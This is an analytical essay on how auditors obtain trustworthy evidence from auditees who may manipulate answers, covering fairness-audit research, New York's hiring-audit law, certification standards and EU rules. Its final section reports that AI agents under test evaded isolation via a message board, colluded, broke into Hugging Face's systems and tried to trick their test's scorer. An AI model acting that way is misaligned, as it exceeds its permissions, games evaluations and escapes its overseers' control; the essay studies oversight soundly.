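Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, calculated how widely the gaps can differ when the family is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. The spread between the largest and smallest possible gap is

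2 − (*a* + *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the shares of each group that the auditor has asked about. A gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a spread of 2 means that she knows nothing. Suppose the 800 applicants were the only possible inputs and she asked about 40 from each group. Then *a* and *b* are both 0.1 and the spread is 1.8. To reduce it to 0.1, she would have to ask about 760 of the 800.

The formula depends only on the share of each group that the auditor asks about, not on which applicants she picks. Whatever a fully flexible model has answered before, it can give any answer about an applicant she hasn't asked about. No method of choosing applicants can therefore do better than drawing the same share of each group at random.

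Real models are less flexible than this, but many can fit an audit set perfectly and remain accurate elsewhere. Godinot and colleagues extended their result to such models. They also ran experiments on linear models, simple neural networks, decision trees and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. They tried about 500 configurations on three datasets of 395 to 22,268 records and audited a tenth of each dataset. More flexible models left a wider spread. On two of the three datasets, the spread came close to its maximum of 2.

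The configurations that predicted best on new data were mostly easy to audit, which is reassuring if the auditee simply wants a good model. But an auditee that wanted to be hard to audit could usually choose the most evasive configuration of its model type and lose less than 1 percent in accuracy. The exceptions were decision trees and linear models on the smallest dataset.

Even with truthful answers and knowledge of the model family, these auditors could do no better than asking random questions when the models were flexible. Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators need either more than black-box access or certificates of fairness that the auditee must generate and the regulator can easily check. An auditor can also look for the same decisions in another source.

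### Comparing the answers with another source

Suppose the auditor can see some decisions as users received them, and can match each one exactly to an answer from the audit interface. If the auditee is honest, the two sources never differ. If a share *γ* of the answers differ and she checks *n* of them at random, the probability that she finds at least one difference is

1 − (1 − *γ*)^*n*.

With 5 percent of answers different and 60 checks, this is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 percent.

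The 40 applicants missing from the employer's export were 5 percent of the original 800. Suppose the applications came through a job board, and the auditor gets the list of applicants from the board. If she draws 60 names from that list and looks each one up in the export, she has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing applicant. She must start from the job board's list, though. If she drew 60 rows from the export and checked them against the job board, they would all match, because the missing applicants are not in the export.

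Smaller discrepancies are harder to find. If the auditee altered only eight answers out of 800, 60 random checks would find at least one of them about 47 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb for large pools, an auditor who wants a 95 percent chance of finding a difference needs about 3 / *γ* checks, where *γ* is the fraction of answers that differ. That is 60 checks if 5 percent of answers differ and 300 if 1 percent do. Systems that fail narrowly are the hardest to catch because they need only a few altered answers to pass.

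The calculation assumes that she picks the checks at random, that the auditee doesn't know which answers she will check, and that the other source is truthful. She also needs to explain any difference she finds, since the auditee may have updated its model between the audit and the decisions, or the job board may have listed somebody twice.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues cite such differences between the data TikTok offered researchers and what its public interface showed during the 2024 European elections. Meta had to deal with inconsistencies in data it had given scientists. A mismatch may be an honest mistake rather than deceit, but such a mistake can still spoil an audit, and the auditor can find it by the same comparison.

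### When the sources match imperfectly

An auditor who compares data from an auditee's audit interface with data from its public system will find some apparent differences even if the auditee is honest, because the two sources rarely match exactly. For example, a hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for gender, whereas the public application form accepts only a CV. The auditor then has to guess gender from first names, and some of her guesses will be wrong.

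Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call such a method of matching a *consistency proxy*. Let *p* be its accuracy when the auditee is honest. An apparent difference arises either when the proxy is right about an altered answer or when it is wrong about an unaltered one, so the expected share of differences is

*r* = *γp* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *p*).

The auditor sets a limit on the number of differences that an honest auditee would exceed no more than 5 percent of the time. The theorem gives her chance of detecting alteration, which is the probability that the number of differences exceeds this limit when each check has probability *r* of producing a difference. The chance rises with the share of altered answers and with the accuracy of the proxy.

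Noise makes the alterations in the earlier example much harder to detect. Suppose the proxy is 94.2 percent accurate. In 60 checks, an honest auditee would produce about 3.5 apparent differences on average. If the auditee altered 5 percent of the answers, the average would be 6.1. To keep the chance of a false accusation under 5 percent, the auditor must find more than seven differences before accusing the auditee. With 5 percent of answers altered, she would find that many only about 27 percent of the time, whereas without noise she would detect the alterations 95 percent of the time. She would need roughly 400 checks to restore that detection rate.

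Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method in a simulation because they had no access to a regulator's interface. They trained a model on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The model gave women a favourable prediction at 0.24 times the rate for men. The researchers gave each person one of 20 common French first names, from which a simple rule could infer gender with 94.2 percent accuracy.

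In the simulation, an auditor with one source wrongly passed the system once the auditee had altered 32 percent of the unfavourable answers about women. (The paper's formula for this blind spot, as printed, gives a negative share at the 0.80 threshold, so the simulation is a better guide.) An auditor who used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checks detected the alteration 70 percent of the time. Under the theorem, detection would be almost certain if 32 percent of *all* answers had been altered. The simulated rate was probably lower because unfavourable answers about women were only part of the total.

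About 340 cross-checks raised detection to 100 percent but left fewer queries for estimating the impact ratio, so the estimate became less accurate. The researchers also tried three other ways of altering the answers, and detection with the same proxy ranged from 37 to 80 percent across all four methods.

A second simulation used COMPAS, a dataset about a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. The model in this simulation was so biased that its impact ratio was close to zero. Hiding the bias required altering so many answers that the auditor caught the auditee almost every time, however she divided her queries.

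The auditee does face a trade-off between looking fair and looking honest, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues overstate it by calling it "inescapable." One kind of alteration went undetected in more than 60 percent of cases. Both simulations also began with severe bias, and an auditee whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 has much less bias to conceal.

The auditor also has to know how accurate her proxy is. In the example with 60 checks, suppose the auditee told her that guessing gender from names was only 90 percent accurate for its applicants. She would then expect about six differences from an honest auditee, so finding six would not make her suspicious. In the paper's other impossibility result, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that an auditee who influences the accuracy figure can always neutralise the test in this way, however many checks the auditor makes. The figure therefore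 has to come from a source the auditee does not influence, such as a national census.

### Relying on what the auditor already knows

An auditor without a record of real decisions may still know enough about the task to recognise implausible answers from the auditee. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls this knowledge the auditor's *prior* and defines it as the set of models she could reasonably expect to encounter. She checks whether the answers are fair and whether they could have come from one of these models.

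The researchers assume that the prior set always contains the auditee's real model, so the auditor never accuses an honest auditee. They also assume that it contains at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor could fail the auditee without asking anything.

The auditor must keep the prior secret. By assumption, some set of answers is both fair and plausible, and an auditee who knows what the auditor considers plausible can find those answers and return them. A public benchmark dataset therefore does not protect against a dishonest auditee, however good its labels are.

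A private dataset of cases with known correct answers offers the auditor some protection. She counts how often the auditee's answers disagree with her labels and becomes suspicious if the count exceeds her tolerance. To calculate how well this works, the 2025 paper treats every possible set of answers as a point in space. The auditor's labels are the centre of a ball whose radius is her tolerance, and the fair sets of answers form a flat surface. An auditee that wants to change as little as possible moves from its real answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor catches it if that point lies outside the ball.

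The auditor's chance of catching the auditee depends on the number of questions and on the distance from her labels to the surface, relative to the ball's radius. If her labels are perfectly fair, the surface runs through the centre of the ball and she never catches the auditee, because making the answers fairer brings them closer to her labels. She always catches the auditee if the surface only just touches the ball. The exact formula assumes that the auditee's real model is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. Nobody has reason to think this is true, but the auditor does not know the actual distribution.

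The experiments used models that predicted employment from Minnesota census records and models that predicted attributes, such as smiling, from photographs of celebrities. Auditees could conceal differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. The researchers then gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 labelled cases and measured how much unfairness an auditee could conceal without exceeding the auditor's tolerance. For smiling, this amount fell to zero as the number of cases grew. In the other three settings, auditees could still conceal some unfairness even when the auditor had many labelled cases.

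The difference comes from how hard the task is. Good models give similar answers about who is smiling, so the auditor can set a low tolerance. On harder tasks, even unaltered answers contain more mistakes, so she has to set a higher tolerance, which can let altered answers pass too. Hiring is probably one of the harder cases. Few auditors know which applicants were qualified, and labels taken from an employer's past decisions may repeat its bias.

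### Hiding the questions

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, keep the questions secret from the auditee instead. They cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had monitored Japanese regulators' searches for scams in its public ad library. An auditee who can see the questions can hide a difference of one percentage point between two groups of 200 cases by changing only two answers.

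An *oblivious audit* prevents the auditee from learning which cases count. It has three steps:

1. The auditor and auditee agree on a large set of candidate cases, say 2,000.
2. The auditee's model answers all of them, and the auditee commits itself to the answers by sending the auditor a cryptographic digest. It cannot change them later without her noticing.
3. The auditor retrieves the answers to a random 400 and computes the gap between the groups.

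The auditor uses *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic technique for fetching a record from a database without revealing which record it was. She learns only the 400 answers she asked for, which matters to an auditee with trade secrets. The method is also fast. One retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one.

Secrecy alone doesn't show that anyone altered the answers. For that, the auditor includes some *canaries*, which are cases whose true answers she already has from outside, for example from the public version of the service. If the auditee altered *m* of the *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries goes unrecognised with probability *q*, she detects the alteration with probability

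1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)^*k*.

With *q* equal to 1, this is the same calculation as for the 60 cross-checks.

Godinot and colleagues claim that a dishonest auditee must now alter far more answers, because it no longer knows which 400 cases matter and has to make all 2,000 look fair. But the chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered, not the number. The canaries are equally likely to reveal two altered answers out of 400 or ten out of 2,000, because both are 0.5 percent, so a larger candidate set does not by itself help the auditor.

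The gain comes from the auditee's uncertainty about the sample. A random sample of 400 answers may look less fair than the full 2,000, so an auditee who wants to be fairly sure of passing must alter a larger share of answers to leave a safety margin. The theorem gives a number of alterations that would be enough to pass with a chosen probability, but it does not prove that the auditee needs that many.

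The experiments covered seven combinations of dataset and protected group. The simulated auditee had to hide half of its original gap. These are three of the results, with 50 canaries:

| Data and groups compared | Original gap (percentage points) | Detection if the auditee knows the questions | Detection in an oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card default, by gender | 2.8 | 20% | 36% |
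| COMPAS, by race | 16.4 | 68% | 90% |
| Hate speech, by language | 0.8 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Detection was often about twice as likely in an oblivious audit, partly because of how the researchers set up the comparison. When the safety margin in their theorem was larger than the gap the audit would tolerate, no amount of alteration could satisfy it, so they let the auditee remove its entire gap instead of half. Judging by the sample sizes they report, this happened in all seven settings. Removing the whole gap takes twice as many alterations as removing half. A less cautious auditee could alter fewer answers, which would make it harder to catch but more likely to fail the fairness test.

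The hate speech result suggests that an auditee's alterations can be hard to detect when one group is small. The smaller group made up only 8 percent of the cases and its gap was tiny, so the auditee could change the result with very few alterations. Even 50 canaries almost never revealed them. Godinot and colleagues recommend sampling the groups more evenly.

They also concede that the auditee knows the candidate set and can still alter its answers across the whole set. The cryptography prevents the auditee from changing answers after committing to them, but the auditee can still commit to answers that its users would never receive. Only the canaries can reveal this, and their labels must come from outside the auditee.

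### A source the auditee does not control

Each of these methods relies on something the auditee cannot tailor to the audit. The cross-checks rely on the decisions users received and an accuracy figure from elsewhere, the 2025 method relies on a private set of labels, and an oblivious audit relies on the canaries. Without such a safeguard, neither a larger sample nor better-chosen questions can make a pass trustworthy if the auditee is dishonest. A tamper-evident log cannot do so either if the answers were already false when they were logged.

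An auditee controls evidence to the extent that it could change that evidence without the auditor noticing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades evidence by a similar test, which also covers the auditee's suppliers and hosts. Although a platform runs its own public website, an auditor can use the site as a check by visiting as an ordinary user. To alter what she sees, the platform would have to recognise her or change what everyone sees. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore want regulators to secure access to public interfaces as well as to dedicated audit interfaces.

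If a hiring tool has no public interface that returns decisions, the auditor can still ask a random sample of applicants what they were told, or get a list of applications from the job board. These sources will be incomplete. Some applicants won't reply, and those who were rejected may be less likely to. But the auditor can allow for known imperfections, provided she doesn't rely on the employer to tell her how large they are.

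Whoever judges the evidence needs at least one source that the auditee does not control before concluding that the system in use meets the criteria. An auditor who cannot get such a source can still report that the answers she received met the criteria, but she should not report that the system itself does.

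## How hiring audits and certification divide the two roles

Few auditors have an outside source of evidence for everything they judge, so they must decide whose testing to rely on. In some of New York City's hiring audits, the company that makes the tool tests it and an auditor verifies the tests. Certification bodies, which certify that a product or organisation meets a standard, often have their own staff examine it, but a colleague who took no part must decide whether to certify it. They may also send a product to a laboratory and base the decision on its results.

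| Arrangement | Who collects | Who checks the collection | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditee tests and an auditor verifies | Auditee | Auditor | Auditor |
| One team in a certification body tests and another decides | Evaluation team | A colleague outside that team | The same colleague or another one |
| A laboratory tests and a certification body decides | Laboratory | Certification body | Certification body |

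The arrangements differ mainly in how much the evidence collector gains if the auditee passes. An auditee that collects its own evidence gains the most. A laboratory may gain nothing, unless it hopes the auditee will hire it again.

### The auditee tests and the auditor verifies

Lam and colleagues set out this arrangement as a procedure with five steps:

1. *Scoping.* The auditor learns what the tool does, how people use it and whether anyone has tested it for bias.
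2. *Document submission.* The auditee sends evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary opinion.
3. *Evidence verification.* She checks whether the evidence is true and reaches a final opinion.
4. *Report.* She publishes the results. The auditee may first read the draft, but only to point out factual errors or important omissions.
5. *Certification.* The tool receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

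In the second step, the auditee collects nearly all the evidence. The auditor can request more, but she has to know what to ask for, so the audit depends heavily on how she verifies what she receives.

Suppose the auditor examines the hypothetical employer whose export lacks 40 rejected applicants. Lam and colleagues suggest, among other methods, watching the auditee's staff repeat a calculation. An employee who recalculates the impact ratio from the export will get 0.83 again, because the same 40 people are missing. The auditor would do better to watch the employee produce the export. Lam and colleagues mention database queries among the records an auditee might submit, and the query used for this export would show the rule that removed the incomplete files.

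### Questioning the auditee's choices under Local Law 144

Lam and colleagues developed their criteria for New York City Council's *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021). Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call it the world's first law to make companies conduct and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced it since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote only if an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

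The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer complies whether the ratio it publishes is 0.75 or 0.95. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), the city's rules also leave the auditor, or whoever sets standards for auditors, to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

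Lam and colleagues' criteria fill this gap on the assumption that the auditee does the analysis. They make it explain the choices behind its numbers:

| The auditee's choice | What it has to show |
|---|---|
| Data | Why the dataset is suitable and recent enough. If it did not use records of real candidates, why not, and where the data came from |
| Demographic labels | How it obtained them. If it inferred them, why the method was appropriate and how its errors affect the ratios |
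| Groups | That they follow the federal categories, or why they do not. The size and selection rate of any group it left out for being under 2 percent of the sample |
| Outcome | Why this outcome counts as success, why any cut-off score is appropriate, and which of the settings that customers can change it tested |
| Results | The uncertainty in each ratio and, for any ratio below 0.8, a justification for the group's disadvantage |

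These criteria mostly require reasons rather than particular answers. The hypothetical employer could pass with its true ratio of 0.75 if it justified group B's disadvantage to the auditor's satisfaction. BABL AI, a firm that uses the criteria, defines a justification as a compelling reason with moral weight, not just an explanation. This definition is demanding, but the auditor decides whether a reason is compelling.

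The question about settings matters because a vendor may test its tool at the default cut-off while its customers use stricter ones. But no criterion expressly requires the auditee to reconcile its dataset with the full list of applicants. The auditee must count people whose race or sex it does not know, but that count would not include the 40 missing applicants, because their race and sex were recorded. An auditor could still ask about them under the general requirement that the auditee show its dataset is suitable.

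Lam and colleagues add two groups of criteria that the law does not mention. One requires the auditee to put a person or, preferably, a committee in charge of the risk of bias, with influence over changes to the product. The other requires an assessment of how the tool might cause bias. They argue that an auditor can't judge the rigour of the numbers without knowing how the organisation produced them. The auditor can also use these criteria to check the statistics. If the risk assessment describes a danger that the statistics don't cover, she can ask why.

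### Two audits of HackerRank

HackerRank, which provides online coding tests for recruitment, has published two BABL AI audits dated July 2024. They are a good test of the procedure because Shea Brown, the lead auditor who signed both, is one of the framework's authors. BABL AI gave its opinion on HackerRank's own testing. It inspected documents and data samples, interviewed employees and observed parts of the analysis, but it does not mention repeating the testing.

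HackerRank (2024) published an audit of its plagiarism detector in which "success" means the system did not flag the candidate for suspected cheating. Women had an impact ratio of 0.98. Among racial groups large enough to count, Black candidates had the lowest ratio, at just under 0.9. BABL AI passed the company on every criterion.

HackerRank did not know the candidates' race or sex, so it inferred both from their names with open-source software. It explained that its contracts protect customers' data and that this software did not require sending the data to another vendor. That is a good reason to keep the data in-house, but it doesn't show that the software is accurate. Wrong guesses mix the groups, which tends to hide differences between them. Suppose half of the people labelled Black belonged to other groups and passed at a rate of 80 percent. To produce the published average of 76.2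 percent, the other half would have passed at 72.4 percent, and their impact ratio would be about 0.84.

The city's published guidance forbids inferred labels. But Lam and colleagues report that regulators indicated, in a public question session and later exchanges, that inference might be acceptable for "test data". The law uses this term for any data other than records of a tool's actual use. BABL AI therefore noted that the city would probably treat HackerRank's dataset as test data, even though the candidates were real.

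The evidence was also old. HackerRank collected the data between November 2022 and February 2023 and ran the test in May 2023, 14 months before the opinion. The criteria ask for a test less than a year old when the audit starts, with some allowance for updates to the system. HackerRank's page gives neither the start date nor any justification for the test's age, so a reader can't tell how the company met this criterion. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing the Audits* that the 2024 audit appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audit. An employer could still rely on the 2024 audit until July 2025, because the one-year legal limit runs from the audit, not from when the data was collected.

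Some of the published figures are wrong. Black candidates' selection rate of 0.762, divided by the highest rate of 0.860, gives 0.886, but the table has 0.866. A second table, which divides each racial group by sex, lists 1,621 Asian candidates where the first lists 1,184. Somebody seems to have swapped the labels for White and Asian candidates, since the selection rates fit once the labels are swapped back. The second table also lists 807 Black men and 807 Black women, with identical selection rates, although the first lists only 1,070 Black candidates in total. These may be copying errors on HackerRank's web page, and none appears to hide a ratio below 0.8, but anyone who added up the rows would have noticed them.

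The other audit published by HackerRank (2024) covers software that analyses webcam pictures for signs of cheating, such as the candidate leaving view or a second person being in the room. HackerRank tested it on FairFace, a public collection of face photographs from Flickr. Every group had a selection rate of 1.000, so every impact ratio was 1.

The published rates cover only the check for a missing face, which BABL AI calls the system's main check. Photographs collected because they show faces are an easy test of whether software can find a face. They provide little evidence of how well it works in a candidate's dim room or with a cheap webcam, where a difference between groups might appear. The description of the sample is also unclear. HackerRank says it drew 100 images per category, but the table lists 2,000 for White men alone.

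In both audits, BABL AI warned that the data were limited in amount and quality and that readers should interpret the conclusions accordingly, but it did not modify its opinion. It also stated that it had not certified either system as free of bias. "PASS" therefore means only that HackerRank's testing met BABL AI's criteria, though an employer or a candidate might take it to mean much more. A tester who had to defend the choice of data before the test, rather than after it, might have chosen something better than FairFace.

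### What researchers and officials found

Gerchick and colleagues spent more than a year looking for audits under the New York law and found 116 in 44 reports. About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16 percent used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the remaining 9 percent used. They cite the HackerRank webcam audit as an example of test data that may have no relation to what a tool does in practice. In another audit, of a company called Landed, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so an auditor could verify every step of the test and still learn nothing about the tool.

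Historical data can also mislead, because the law lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose the invented employer's vendor adds another customer with 2,000 applicants in each group, and the tool advances 40 percent of that customer's applicants in group A and 38 percent in group B. The pooled impact ratio is about 0.92, and the first employer can publish that figure even though its own ratio is 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data an audit included.

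Missing demographic data was the most widespread problem. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. If *n* members of the group applied, *s* succeeded and *x* applicants have no label, the group's true selection rate lies between

*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*).

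HackerRank's plagiarism audit had 1,053 candidates of unknown race and 1,070 known to be Black, about 815 of whom had the favorable outcome. The impact ratio for Black candidates is their rate of favorable outcomes divided by the highest group's rate. If all the candidates of unknown race were Black, that ratio could be anywhere from 0.45, if none of them had the favorable outcome, to 1.02, if all of them did.

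Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes are very unlikely. The ratio would fall to 0.80 if about 115 of the unlabelled candidates were Black and flagged, and no other unlabelled candidates were Black. If the system flagged unlabelled candidates as often as the rest, it flagged about 220 of them, so more than half of those would have to be Black. For HackerRank, errors in the inferred labels are probably a greater concern than missing labels. Across all the audits that gave the necessary numbers, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the extreme case. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as labelled applicants.

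Just over half of the audits contained at least one unfavorable result, an impact ratio below 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave passes even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone on anything. According to their references, the audits with missing data were BABL AI's reviews of a tool made by Eightfold.

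A public record containing only passes may reflect which audits are published rather than how lenient auditors are. According to the method that BABL AI appended to the HackerRank audits, the auditor drafts a report and certifies the system if the auditee passes. Lam and colleagues' paper, by contrast, provides for certificates that record a failure. If clients who would fail never get a report, the public sees only passes, however strict the auditor is. Lam and colleagues also describe commercial pressure on auditors. Auditees can shop for a favourable opinion, and an auditor who adopts stricter independence rules than the law requires risks losing business.

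Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so outsiders cannot tell whether an employer without an audit report is breaking the law or has no tool that falls under it. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. They had identified only 13 distinct audit reports, according to Gerchick and colleagues.

New York City could have checked compliance with its AI hiring law, but it seldom did. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, 75 percent of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed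 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

The officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Their second review caught little, much like those in accounting experiments where reviewers miss planted errors. But the Comptroller's staff found more in the same documents, so better reading helps even without new measurements. The city has since agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would let officials see something the employer had not already written up.

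### One team tests and another decides

Certification bodies have had rules for dividing these roles since long before anyone audited hiring software. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services, divides their work into evaluation, review and decision. Anyone who reviews the results or decides on the certificate must have taken no part in the evaluation, though one person may both review and decide. The body can pay others to do the testing, but it must make the decision itself.

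In the hiring example, one employee of the certification body would test the tool, and a colleague would read the test file and decide on certification. The rule separates tester from reviewer but does less to limit the client's financial influence, because the client pays the body that employs both. ISO/IEC 17065 has other rules to protect impartiality, but the client still chooses its certifier. The separation also doesn't require the reviewer to repeat any tests, so she may end up approving whatever the tester gives her.

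ISO/IEC 42006:2025 applies to bodies that certify AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies what such a system must contain. ISO/IEC 42006 adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, which requires the people who decide on a certificate to be different from those who carried out the audit.

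These auditors examine an organisation more than its software. They might ask the invented employer whether it has a rule for handling incomplete applications, who approves exceptions and whether staff follow the rule. They could find the 40 dropped files that way, perhaps more easily than a statistician who receives only the export. But they don't have to calculate an impact ratio, and the employer could have an exemplary procedure for monitoring a tool whose ratio is 0.75. Much of their evidence is records that the auditee made for its own purposes, and although the second team leads to a more careful judgement of those records, it doesn't make them more reliable.

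### A laboratory tests and another body decides

ISO/IEC 17065 also allows a certification body to send products to an outside laboratory, which must meet the relevant requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. The laboratory, not the auditee, runs the tests and reports the results. The certification body then decides whether to certify the product, so neither organization judges its own work.

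The standard allows a certification body to use the client's own laboratory, provided that the body manages the work in a way that gives confidence in the results and keeps records to justify that confidence. This arrangement is similar to Lam and colleagues' procedure. The body may also rely on tests done before the client applied, if it takes responsibility for them.

Even an independent laboratory usually reaches a hosted hiring tool through an interface that the vendor controls, so it may accurately measure a version that no employer uses. It avoids this problem with a toaster because it can buy one in a shop and be fairly sure that customers get the same product. For a hiring tool, the certification body should ask how the laboratory obtained the system as well as how it tested it.

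The EU's AI Act provides for *notified bodies*, independent organisations that national authorities designate to assess certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The provider submits technical documentation, including its own test results. The notified body examines this documentation and can demand more evidence or further tests. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. It may have access to the training and test data, but it may have access to the model's internals only when other reasonable means of checking have failed. If the provider agrees, the body can subcontract work, for instance to a laboratory, but it remains responsible for the result.

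A notified body first verifies the provider's evidence and runs its own tests only when it has doubts. This saves effort but works badly when incomplete evidence looks complete. For example, an export of 760 tidy rows gives the body no reason to run tests, even if records are missing. It would find more such omissions if it also tested a random sample of submissions, as engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat.

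Most hiring tools won't undergo even this check. The Act classes them as high-risk but lets their providers assess their own compliance without a notified body. Notified bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

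### When platform auditors must test for themselves

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. She can run tests of her own, including tests of algorithms, and does not have to choose once and for all between relying on the company's evidence and collecting hers. Lam and colleagues note that the detailed rules make her analyse the risks of the audit before she selects her methods. Those rules distinguish three kinds:

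- *Inherent risk* is the risk that the platform breaks a rule because of what it is and does.
- *Control risk* is the risk that the platform's own controls fail to prevent or correct the problem.
- *Detection risk* is the risk that the auditor misses it.

Financial auditors often treat the overall risk of a wrong opinion as the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If an auditor wants to keep the overall risk to 5 percent, and puts inherent risk at 50 percent and control risk at 40 percent, she can accept a detection risk of 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4), or 25 percent. If she has no confidence in the platform's controls, control risk is 100 percent and she can accept a detection risk of only 10 percent, so she has to test more. The percentages are rough judgements, but to do the calculation she has to state how far she relies on the company.

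The auditor must end with an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the platform complied, whereas New York's law requires no verdict. Her estimate of control risk is the weak point, because she learns about the controls largely from the platform's documents and staff. If the platform convinces her that its controls are better than they are, she will test less. She can guard against this by trying some of the controls herself before settling on an estimate, for example by posting a few items that break the platform's rules and seeing whether it removes them.

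## How outside evaluators of frontier AI developers get their evidence

Outside evaluators of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. They may test a model themselves, review tests the developer has run, or read the developer's internal records. In each case the developer supplies the material, so its agreement with the evaluators largely determines what they can find. An auditor under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, can demand a platform's data and enter its premises.

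Outside evaluators answer agreed questions or judge particular claims, and nobody has settled the criteria that a frontier model must meet. Most of their work does not end in a pass or a fail, so it is not an audit in Lam and colleagues' strict sense.

### Reading OpenAI's records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools.) *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports findings from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from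 one another, had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how to trick the program that scored their cybersecurity test.

On July 29, the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such cases: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and how they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. This was a sensible question because an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the test's target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, though the answer also shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI.

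The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The last exclusion looked more important in November, when California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The METR report can neither support nor refute this allegation, because it covers only June 26 to July 13, dates that OpenAI chose.

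The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their main evidence was the message board and the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote down as it worked. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested datasets, which OpenAI's staff extracted.

| Visit | Records | What the investigators could conclude |
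|---|---|---|
| July 30–31 | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first, then 200 more transcripts and a fuller set of 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
| August 5–6 | The same 285 or so transcripts and 1.2 million entries | How agents reasoned about ethics and what kinds of messages they sent, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 transcripts in all | Who wrote which messages and how the agents' joint projects developed |

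OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much this selection missed, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. With so small a sample, the true share of attack messages they could trace might have been anywhere from 4 to 48 percent. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, so the investigators' search had missed half of those six. OpenAI also checked about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

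This method starts from a list that doesn't depend on the records under suspicion, like drawing names from the job board's list in the hiring example. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript from the relevant test runs that contained the message board's address. This simple selection rule was close to one the investigators had proposed. The investigators repeated the check and concluded that the agents in the new set had produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimated that they could read a little over 90 percent of the activity.

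The fuller records also let the investigators correct a mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that directed much of the work.

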